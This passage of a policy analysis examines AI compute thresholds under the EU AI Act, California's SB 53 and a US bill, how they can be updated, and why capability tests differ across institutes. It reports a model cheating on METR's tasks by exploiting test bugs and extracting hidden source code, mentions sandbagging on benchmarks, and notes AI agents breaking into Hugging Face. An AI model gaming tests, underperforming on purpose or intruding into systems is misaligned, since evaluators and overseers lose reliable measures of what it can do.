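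If compute falls in proportion to cost, a model that once needed 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP in total would need only 1.1 × 10^25. California's law would no longer cover it, but it would still be just above the EU threshold. A model that once needed half as much compute would fall below the EU threshold.

Epoch thinks something similar happened at OpenAI. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Each earlier generation of GPT had taken about 100 times as much compute as the one before. According to Epoch, OpenAI applied the new techniques to a smaller model because competition left it too little time to run the experiments needed to apply them at GPT-4.5's scale.

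OpenAI hasn't published either figure, and it isn't clear whether GPT-5 would count as a frontier model in California. Epoch's list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would place both models below 10^26. But that estimate comes from benchmark scores, and if it were too low by the method's average error, the true figure would be about 1.4 × 10^26. Grok 4 cost xAI around $500 million to train, and Epoch expects that GPT-4.5 cost almost as much, which also suggests a larger training run.

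The pattern is clearer across the best models of that period. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If most state-of-the-art models took less than three times that, or 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, they were below California's threshold, although many would have been above the EU's.

This effect may be temporary. Epoch cites an estimate that compute for this kind of reinforcement learning is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would soon make up much of the total compute budget, and further gains would again require more training compute. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5. But smaller developers can still apply the new methods to modest models, which may stay below the thresholds for longer.

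Erben and colleagues describe a worse case, in which developers keep improving the same pre-trained models with methods that need little compute. They say this would make compute thresholds useless for prevention, but they saw no sign of it in their data. GPT-5 looks like a partial example, since most of its improvement seems to have come after pre-training.

Reinforcement learning also makes compute harder to count, because most of the computation can go into producing attempts rather than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that taught itself the board game Go, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose a single move and 10^11 to train on it. The usual 6 × N × D estimate would have missed more than 99% of the computation.

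In the JRC study, Erben and colleagues would count the attempts, because they depend on the state of the model in training and are of little use for training another. They would leave out reusable synthetic data, such as worked examples that any developer could train on. The Commission's guidelines count both kinds if the data is private. A regulator could therefore adopt the EU's threshold with the JRC study's counting rule and still cover different models from the EU.

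### More computation per answer

A model can also do better without further training if its user lets it reason for longer, or has it make 100 attempts and keeps the best one. No compute threshold captures this improvement. Erben and colleagues consider it outside the scope of thresholds aimed at developers because it happens after the developer has finished the model. They would count such techniques only when a developer uses them during training.

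Adding the computation used to generate answers to the training total wouldn't solve the problem. Take a model with 100 billion parameters that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. An answer with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 2 × 10^16 FLOP, so a billion such answers take 2 × 10^25. The total would be well above the EU threshold, but only because many people had used the model. The computation used on a single task would be a better measure, but the customer often decides how much to use.

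Capability criteria are also less reliable when a model's test results depend on how long it reasons. A model might fail a test when it has a minute to reason and pass when it has a day. Two regulators that use the same test and pass mark could classify it differently if they allow different amounts of time.

### Distillation

Distillation is one of several ways to derive a cheaper model from a capable one. Maldonado also names pruning, which removes parameters, and quantisation, which stores them less precisely. All three weaken the link between a model's own training compute and its capabilities, because most of the computation went into training the original model.

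Erben and colleagues give an example from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to solve 80% of its problems. In one experiment, researchers trained small models further on high-quality synthetic data. A model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% using only about 2% of the compute of its original training. Even a model with 125 million parameters reached 63%.

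Small models like these still seem to lack larger models' ability to reason across subjects, so a cheap model can match a far more expensive one on a benchmark without matching it in general. A regulator using the compute criterion can therefore miss a capable distilled model, while one using a narrow capability test can mistake a limited model for a frontier model.

Capabilities also spread quickly through open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that frontier capabilities will probably be widely available in less than a year. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Distillation is only one possible reason for this rapid spread. Whatever the cause, a regulator who wants to control a fixed capability would soon have to deal with many developers,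 some with little revenue.

### Many agents working together

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. A company can run 1,000 copies of the same model as agents that divide up a project and check each other's work. Every copy has the same parameters, so 1,000 agents require no more training compute than one. If the agents use models from several developers, no single developer is responsible for the whole arrangement.

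The nearest case the JRC study considers is an ensemble, in which software sends each question to the most suitable of several models or picks the best of their answers. The study doesn't add up the models' compute. It argues that an ensemble usually can't do anything that none of its members can do, so if no member has high-impact capabilities, the ensemble probably doesn't either.

That argument is less convincing for agents that divide up the work. A single agent might run out of time or lose track of a large project that 1,000 agents could finish. The relevant capability belongs to the system, but the EU and California both classify models. Testers would have to run the model as a group of agents to find that capability, and the result would depend on how many agents they used and how the agents communicated.

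### Capability, revenue and designation

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), another of the JRC studies, proposes a capability criterion that doesn't depend on training compute. A regulator would test models on a set of benchmarks covering knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. The benchmarks would be weighted using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds which combinations of scores account for most of the differences between models. The regulator would then compare a model's weighted total with that of a reference model. The study uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example reference model but leaves the choice to the regulator.

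A definition based on benchmark scores would cope well with efficiency gains and reinforcement learning, because benchmarks measure what a model can do, however the developer trained it. The study recommends updating the benchmarks and the reference model every six months. But as with the compute threshold, regulators would have to decide whether the category should grow. Keeping GPT-4o as the reference would cover more models each year, while replacing it with the latest model would keep the category small. Developers could also make a model deliberately underperform on the benchmarks, which researchers call sandbagging.

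Revenue doesn't depend on how a developer trains its models, but cheaper methods let companies with little revenue build capable ones. In California, these companies would avoid the heavier duties. The FRONTIER Act bill uses total AI spending instead, which might work better for large laboratories. Epoch reports projections that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's. Much of that money pays for experiments, which the EU's compute count leaves out. A spending test would still miss a small company that distils someone else's model.

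A regulator can designate a model whatever its training method, provided the regulator knows enough about the model. The number of users is one useful signal, which a regulator can measure without knowing anything about training. Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025) propose that developers report this number once it passes a certain level. That would help regulators identify popular models, but not a dangerous one with few users. Two regulators with the power to designate models could also reach different decisions from the same evidence.

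### Compute as a first filter

Despite these problems, Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, considers training compute the most suitable metric for deciding which models need a closer look. The JRC study on compute, which Heim co-wrote, makes a similar case. Developers can estimate compute before training, outsiders can check it at least roughly, and a compute threshold mostly affects companies that can afford the duties. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise describes a threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny, such as reporting and evaluations. On this view, a threshold only has to identify the models worth examining, which it can do even if compute is a poor measure of risk.

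Critics doubt that compute thresholds will stay useful for long. The researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and capability was becoming less predictable, that the EU and US thresholds had no clear scientific basis, and that fixed numbers would soon go out of date. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* acknowledges that compute is easy to verify and to apply across different systems, but also warns of its limitations. Cohere develops AI models, so it has an interest in the outcome. Maldonado wants Congress to direct the center at NIST to develop and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities.

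Erben and colleagues accept much of Hooker's criticism, but reply that the EU doesn't need to lower its threshold to deal with capable small models, because the Commission can designate them. That is a good answer in the EU, where a developer can also try to rebut the presumption if the threshold covers a model by mistake. California's law has neither designation nor rebuttal to correct such mistakes, so the case for compute as a first filter is weaker there.

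Later checks can be more expensive because they apply to fewer models. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend reserving the most rigorous safety evaluations for models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses. But a distilled model below the compute threshold might never be tested for capability. A regulator could reduce this risk by also testing some well-known models below the threshold. This needn't cost much under the method Hobbhahn and colleagues propose, because a model that does poorly on one benchmark doesn't have to be tested on the rest.

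## How each law's definition can be changed, and how quickly

Designation and rebuttal correct a compute threshold one model at a time. Correcting it for every model requires changing the threshold itself. In the EU, the Commission can change it unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects. South Korea's president can change it by decree. In California, only the legislature can. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would let a federal official raise the threshold, but apparently not lower it.

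### Delegated acts in the EU

Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, as consolidated on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts to amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. The wording makes this a duty, but the Commission itself judges when a change is necessary, and Article 51(3) sets no date for a review.

Article 51(3) names two developments that could justify changing the threshold: algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because it makes larger training runs affordable. The reference to the state of the art somewhat favours raising it, but the Commission could probably defend either change.

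A delegated act can also add benchmarks and indicators, so the Commission would not need new legislation to adopt a capability test like the one Hobbhahn and colleagues propose.

The procedure, set out on the European Commission's *Article 97* page, has four steps:

1. The Commission consults experts chosen by each member state.
2. It adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time.
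3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three.
4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. This can happen sooner if both tell the Commission that they won't object.

The European Parliament or the Council can block the delegated act, but Article 97 does not let them amend it. If the Commission notified them of a new threshold on 10 December 2026, it would normally take effect in March 2027, or in June if one of them asked for more time. The Commission would also need time to draft the act before notifying them, and Article 97 sets no time limit for drafting.

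Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, although acts already in force stay valid. The power lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends.

Ordinary legislation isn't always slower than a delegated act. The Commission published its draft Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, on 19 November 2025 (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, 2026). The final version entered into force just over eight months later, on 27 July 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). A delegated act with a few months of drafting and an extended objection period could take as long. But lawmakers had a particular reason to hurry with the Omnibus, because it postponed duties that were about to apply. The Omnibus left the Act's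 compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

The Commission can also change which models exceed the threshold by revising its guidelines on how to count compute, which doesn't require approval from Parliament or the Council. For example, if it stopped counting discarded synthetic data, the small distilled model's total would fall from 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP to 4.6 × 10^24, less than half the threshold. The Act refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training, which limits how far the Commission can go but clearly leaves it some room.

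### The EU's scientific panel

The panel of 60 independent experts that advises the AI Office can't change the threshold, but it can advise on which models belong in the systemic-risk category and how to evaluate them. It can also send the office a qualified alert, which is a formal warning about a particular model.

The panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission can respond by requesting documents, evaluating the model or requesting measures from the developer. This may lead it to designate the model.

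The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for alerts. A majority of all panel members must support an alert, which is 31 votes if every seat is filled. The AI Office then has two weeks to process it. If the office asks for more information, the alert doesn't count as complete until the panel supplies it, so the two weeks can start later. The office can also close the alert without taking measures.

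An alert is probably the quickest way for outside experts to get the Commission to look at a capable model below 10^25 FLOP. Evidence is hard to get because the developer holds most of it. The expert leading one of the panel's tasks can ask the AI Office to have the Commission request documents from a developer, but only if a third of the panel's members support it. The office can refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate.

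The Commission took almost a year to set up the panel. It called for applications in June 2025 and appointed the members on 1 June 2026, two months before its enforcement powers took effect. Members serve renewable two-year terms, and at least four-fifths must be nationals of an EU country, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. They can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

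The European Commission's list of panel members includes Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the proposal for a benchmark-based test, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on self-improving AI systems and on incidents in which developers lost control of models.

### The debate over the EU threshold

The Commission has considered changing the 10^25 threshold since at least the summer of 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission planned to brief member states' representatives at the AI Board's meeting on 18 September.

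Bengio and other experts also wanted the threshold revised and a rebuttal mechanism added. The Act already lets developers rebut the presumption, so it isn't clear what the mechanism would have added. The Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its broader plans to simplify EU digital law, since it could change the number by delegated act.

In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre published the study in which Erben and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The Omnibus proposal in November did not include a new threshold, which is consistent with the Commission's preference.

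LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal Commission note from early February 2026, seen by the news service MLex, that listed the Commission's priorities for the year. The top priority was a procedural act for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, including fines, and the review of the compute threshold was also a priority. The Commission gave lower priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria, although it was uncertain whether that ruled out adopting them in 2026. If these are the criteria for designation, the Commission planned to review the threshold before working on the main tool for correcting the threshold's errors.

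A review doesn't commit the Commission to changing the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't promised a change by April 2026, although experts and national governments had urged it to act and developers were expected to release tens of models above the threshold within months. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect that August with the threshold unchanged.

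On 23 November 2026, the official text still set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act to change it. Even if the Commission adopted one in early December, it could take effect before the end of the year only if Parliament and the Council both quickly waived their right to object.

The Commission hasn't publicly explained the delay, as far as is known, and there are reasonable arguments for and against raising the threshold. A higher threshold would let its staff concentrate on fewer models. The AI Office has only about 40 people in its safety unit, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), while Epoch's list already had 33 models above the threshold in mid-2025. But raising it would have looked like a retreat after the summer of 2026, when AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke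 into the AI company Hugging Face. The same newsletter reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, criticised the Commission for failing to keep pace with AI and for weak enforcement.

### California, New York and Illinois

California sets a fixed timetable for reviewing its definitions but gives no official the power to change them. Under the section of SB 53 reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether and how to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The first recommendation is due by 1 January 2027. In August 2026, the State of California's list of required reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed that none had been filed.

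The department sends its recommendations to the legislature, which can adopt, change or ignore them. California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass, so a recommendation delivered on the last permitted day probably couldn't change the threshold before January 2028. An urgency law can take effect immediately, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

The department's instructions favour a threshold that rises over time. Under them, the definition of a frontier model should cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and the definition of a frontier developer should cover companies that are themselves at the frontier. When two independent companies share a model's training, the model can be left without a frontier developer. Under the second instruction, the department could also help close this gap by proposing to count the compute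 that the second company inherited.

The department's mandate includes harmonisation, but mainly within the United States. The department must take account of similar thresholds in federal law and international standards. Where a federal law or regulation has adopted a definition, it must also align with that definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. The list of what it must consider doesn't include other countries' laws, so the department may look at the EU's threshold but doesn't have to.

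New York and Illinois also set the 10^26 threshold in statute, so only their legislatures can change it unless the statute gives an agency that power. New York's legislature has already amended its definition once, when it adopted California's language in March 2026. If California's legislature raised its threshold, New York and Illinois would keep the old one until they amended their own statutes.

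### The FRONTIER Act bill

The FRONTIER Act bill would move this power from the legislature to the executive. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could issue rules raising the compute, revenue and spending thresholds. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the official would have to set them to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. The summary doesn't mention a power to lower them.

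A power to raise the threshold but not lower it suits a regulator who wants to follow the leading models as their training runs grow, but it doesn't help when training becomes more efficient. If developers learned to use 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model that could help cause a catastrophe, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it, and Congress would have to pass another act. There is a democratic argument for this split, because the official could relieve companies of duties but only elected lawmakers could impose duties on new ones.

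The Under Secretary could still widen coverage indirectly. The bill counts the original training run and any later "substantial modification" towards the 10^26 threshold, and it requires the Under Secretary to write criteria for what is substantial. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then trains it further with 2 × 10^25. If the further training counts as substantial under the criteria, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the bill covers the model. Otherwise the total stays at 9 × 10^25, below the threshold.

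The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write these criteria and two other sets of rules, one on developers' risk frameworks and one on licensing outside assessors. The summary gives no deadline for reviewing the thresholds.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in the areas it covers, including catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says this is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. If the bill passed and the courts applied it to those laws, one federal threshold would largely replace the states' three copies. There would be fewer American definitions to keep in line with each other, but a mistake in the federal threshold would affect the whole country.

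### Why US federal rulemaking is slow

A federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take public comments, consider them and then issue a final rule. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) collects agencies' own estimates of how long this takes, which range from six months to more than four years. The average is about a year and a half at the Department of Transportation and three and a half years at the Food and Drug Administration. A small change to a definition might be quicker.

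Congress can speed up rulemaking by setting the frequency of updates in the law, or by letting an agency issue a rule first and take comments afterwards. An agency can also skip some or all of the process for "good cause", for example in a national security emergency. In 1992 a federal appeals court considered the case of an agency that had relied on this exception for decades to issue weekly limits on the sale of farm produce, because it couldn't predict the market and the weather a month ahead. A yearly update to a compute threshold leaves far more time for comments, so an agency would probably need a more specific reason to skip them.

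Linking a rule to a technical standard still leaves the delay, because the agency must name the version it adopts and has to amend the rule when the standards body publishes a new one. Congress can include future versions of a standard in a statute, as it did with the United States Pharmacopoeia in its definition of a drug.

When an agency changes a definition, companies can challenge the change in court. Until 2024, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a doctrine known as Chevron deference. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright*. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, although they may still find the agency's reasoning persuasive.

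Van Arsdale and Frazier point out that Congress can expressly authorise an agency to define a term, citing a pesticide law that lets an official declare an organism to be a pest. The end of Chevron deference mostly affects agencies that rely on vague wording. Garcia therefore goes too far in the introduction to *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026) when concluding that legislators must now get definitions right themselves because they can no longer delegate this to agencies.

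Suppose a law covered "frontier models" without giving a number, and an agency set the threshold at 10^26 operations. If the agency later lowered it to 3 × 10^25, a court could decide for itself whether the newly covered models were "frontier" and reject the change. If the law instead allowed the agency to set and revise the number, the court would mainly ask whether the agency had stayed within that power and given good reasons. The FRONTIER Act bill would expressly allow a rule that raised the threshold, but a rule that lowered it would probably fail.

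Express wording also helps satisfy the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. Van Arsdale and Frazier think defining frontier AI could plausibly be such a matter. The separate non-delegation doctrine requires Congress to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Courts have applied this requirement leniently, and the bill's instruction to cover developers who present catastrophic risk would probably meet it. However, some commentators expect the Supreme Court to become stricter.

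### When regulators update at different times

Two regulators can agree on the right threshold and still have different ones for years because they update at different intervals. Suppose both start at 10^25 FLOP and want to triple the threshold for each year that passes. Regulator A updates every year, while Regulator B updates every three years, applying all three years' increases at once.

| Years since the start | Regulator A | Regulator B | Ratio |
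|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 9 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 1 |

After A's second update, the thresholds differ by a factor of nine for a year. A developer that releases a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP during that year has duties under B's law but not under A's, although both regulators agree that the model shouldn't be covered. The thresholds match again after B's update in the third year and stay matched until A's next update, so they are the same for one year in every three. If B updated every five years, the ratio would reach 3^4, or 81.

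If both wanted to lower the threshold instead, the slower regulator would miss models that both thought dangerous enough to cover.

Slow procedures have a similar effect even when both regulators start on the same day. The next table again assumes threefold growth and shows how far the right threshold moves while a change is being made.

| Procedure | Time | Growth in the right threshold |
|---|---|---|
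| EU objection period, without an extension | 3 months | 1.3 times |
| EU objection period, with an extension | 6 months | 1.7 times |
| The EU's Digital Omnibus, from proposal to entry into force | About 8 months | 2.1 times |
| California, from a recommendation on 1 January to a law in force a year later | 1 year | 3 times |
| Average US Department of Transportation rule | 1.5 years | 5.2 times |
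| Average US Food and Drug Administration rule | 3.5 years | 47 times |

A regulator can allow for the delay by choosing a threshold that will be right when the change takes effect. But that requires forecasting training compute, and estimates of how fast it grows differ widely.

### Speed, legal certainty and democratic control

Fast procedures are needed because a threshold that takes three and a half years to change will be badly out of date the day it takes effect, if the technology develops at close to the assumed rate. The delay matters most in California, where the threshold is the definition. In the EU, exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption that a model is covered, so a model as capable as the best ones remains covered even if the Commission raises the threshold too far.

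Developers have good reason to want stable rules, because they plan large training runs months ahead. Suppose a developer begins a run of 5 × 10^25 operations where the threshold is 10^26, and the regulator then lowers the threshold to 3 × 10^25. The developer now has duties for that model that it did not plan for. A transition period would solve most of this problem. Raising the threshold is easier on developers, although a company may have just paid for a risk assessment that is no longer required. Yearly changes on a known date would probably disrupt developers less than rare changes without warning.

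A more serious objection to changing thresholds quickly is the loss of democratic control, because changing a threshold is partly a political decision. Only two of the 33 models on Epoch's list have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, so raising the EU threshold to that level could free many developers from the presumption. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to help their own companies. Others may care more about keeping capable models under supervision, and nobody can decide between these aims through technical study.

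Defenders of delegation can point out that, under the EU procedure, elected politicians set the purpose of the law and keep a veto over its details. But they cannot amend what the Commission proposes. If the Commission proposed a threshold of 10^26 and most members of Parliament preferred 3 × 10^25, they could only accept the proposal or reject it and keep 10^25.

A full legislative vote lets politicians choose any number, but it also opens the rest of the law to change. The Omnibus postponed duties for high-risk AI systems and added new prohibitions, and the March 2026 amendments in New York removed coverage of distilled models. Whether such changes are a drawback depends on one's view of the original law, but they are a risk for harmonisation because a vote called to align one number could create new differences in other provisions.

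The EU's experience suggests that the formal procedure is often not the main cause of delay. If the Commission had adopted a new threshold on the day of its planned briefing in September 2025, the change could have been in force by March 2026, even with an extended objection period. The Commission already had the legal power and the support of outside experts and the EU's two largest economies. From 2027, California's Department of Technology will have to tell the legislature every year whether the state law's definitions still fit the technology. Article 51(3) doesn't require the Commission to do this by any date.

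## Getting comparable results when different institutes test the same model

The Commission could use its power under Article 51(3) to add a capability test to the EU's compute threshold. This could cover the efficient and distilled models that a compute threshold misses. If other regulators adopted the same test, they would need to get roughly the same score for the same model, but at present two competent institutes can get very different scores.

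Suppose two institutes want to know how good a model is at hacking. They may choose different tasks from the several public sets, some of which are much harder than others. They may differ in elicitation, for example because one writes better prompts. One may use a harness that gives the model better tools or a longer memory, or let the model reason for longer. Even if they do all of this identically, they may score the same output differently.

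Even a minor choice, such as how to count repeated attempts, can greatly change a score. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task each time it tries, an institute that averages ten attempts will report a score of about 20%. An institute that counts the task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeds has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of recording it as solved. The average measures the model's reliability, but the higher figure may be more useful to a regulator worried about attackers, who can often try again.

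### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple grid games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games, and the score compares the number of actions the model needs with the number a person needs.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses. According to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and a model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations (compaction).

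| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The best scores were 62.7% on the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter, for about $19,000. Reasoning effort changed scores a lot on the Standard harness but hardly at all on the Provider Adapter, so a regulator couldn't convert one kind of score into the other by adding a fixed number.

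OpenAI had described the same effect in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra is consistent with this result.

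ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. The Standard harness compares models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with its developer's own tools. A regulator who wants to know what a model could help someone do should probably look at the higher score, since OpenAI's products use the same two settings.

Mixing the two kinds of score is an easy mistake. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the lower score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

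A developer trying to rebut the EU's presumption of high-impact capabilities could make the same comparison deliberately. If it tested its own model on a basic harness and quoted its competitors' best published scores, a model as good as Astra would appear 37 points behind.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this isn't how long the model can keep running.

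The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task didn't allow. In one task, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness.

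METR normally counts attempts with cheating as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The longest estimate is about 24 times the shortest, although all three come from the same test data.

Each rule for scoring attempts that involve cheating has a drawback. Counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it didn't show. Excluding such attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

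Institutes that agree on a scoring rule could still get different results. An institute that doesn't notice a model cheating will count the cheating as success. METR also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to conclude that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

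### What a capability threshold would have to specify

Suppose a law covered every model with a 50% time horizon of at least 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be below the threshold under METR's usual scoring rule and above it under the other two. Even if the law required the usual rule, it would also have to state whether the best estimate counts or one end of the interval, because the interval runs from 5 to 40 hours. A cautious regulator might use the upper end and cover the model. A regulator that required strong evidence before imposing duties might use the lower end and exempt it.

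Two regulators with the same threshold therefore also need the same version of the task set, the same or an equivalent harness, the same limits on computation and attempts, and the same rules for scoring, cheating and uncertainty. A statute could state the purpose of the test and leave these details to a document that experts can revise, such as official guidance or a technical standard. Putting the details in the statute itself would be a mistake, because OpenAI tripled a score by changing two settings, and no legislature can keep up with changes like that.

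Developers can train their models for a very precise test, or find a harness setting that keeps a model just below the threshold. Regulators could avoid this by weighing several kinds of evidence, as METR did, but developers would then find the result harder to predict, and two regulators could weigh the same evidence differently. A fixed test seems better as a first filter, but the broader assessment is probably worth the loss of predictability for a decision about a particular model, such as designation by the Commission.

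### The International Network

Ten governments compare their testing methods in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and held its first meeting in San Francisco.

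In December 2025 the Network's members met in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that they confirmed a new mandate and a new name, which drops the word "safety". The Network now concentrates on the science of measuring what AI can do. The UK coordinates its work in 2026.

The narrower mandate probably helps keep the United States in the group. The US wants its participation to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The EU and the US regulate frontier models very differently, but both need to know how to measure a model's capabilities.

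### The first two joint exercises

The members have run three joint testing exercises, mainly to learn about the testing methods rather than the models. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on public benchmarks in October and November 2024. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the results for two of the benchmarks.

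| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics (% correct) | 96.2, corrected from 89.9 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0, reading comprehension (F1 score) | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes had the model reason step by step and gave it eight worked examples, and the US and Singapore used the same eight. Their first results still differed by more than five points. The teams shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together, which revealed causes that the published scores alone wouldn't have shown. The causes were limits on the length of the model's reasoning and the way their software picked out the final answer. Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points after the correction, having first made it appear that the model made more than two and a half times as many mistakes.

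On SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that have no answer in the text, the institutes used different prompts on purpose. The US team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving the prompt. The British and Singaporean teams gave basic instructions, and Singapore added four examples. The US score was almost ten points higher than the British one. This time there was no bug to fix, so the institutes' only options were to agree on how much effort to put into prompts or to report a range of results.

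The US institute also ran a multilingual test, MMMLU, in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, which may have contributed to the gap.

The second exercise, published in 2025, looked at languages more closely. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules.

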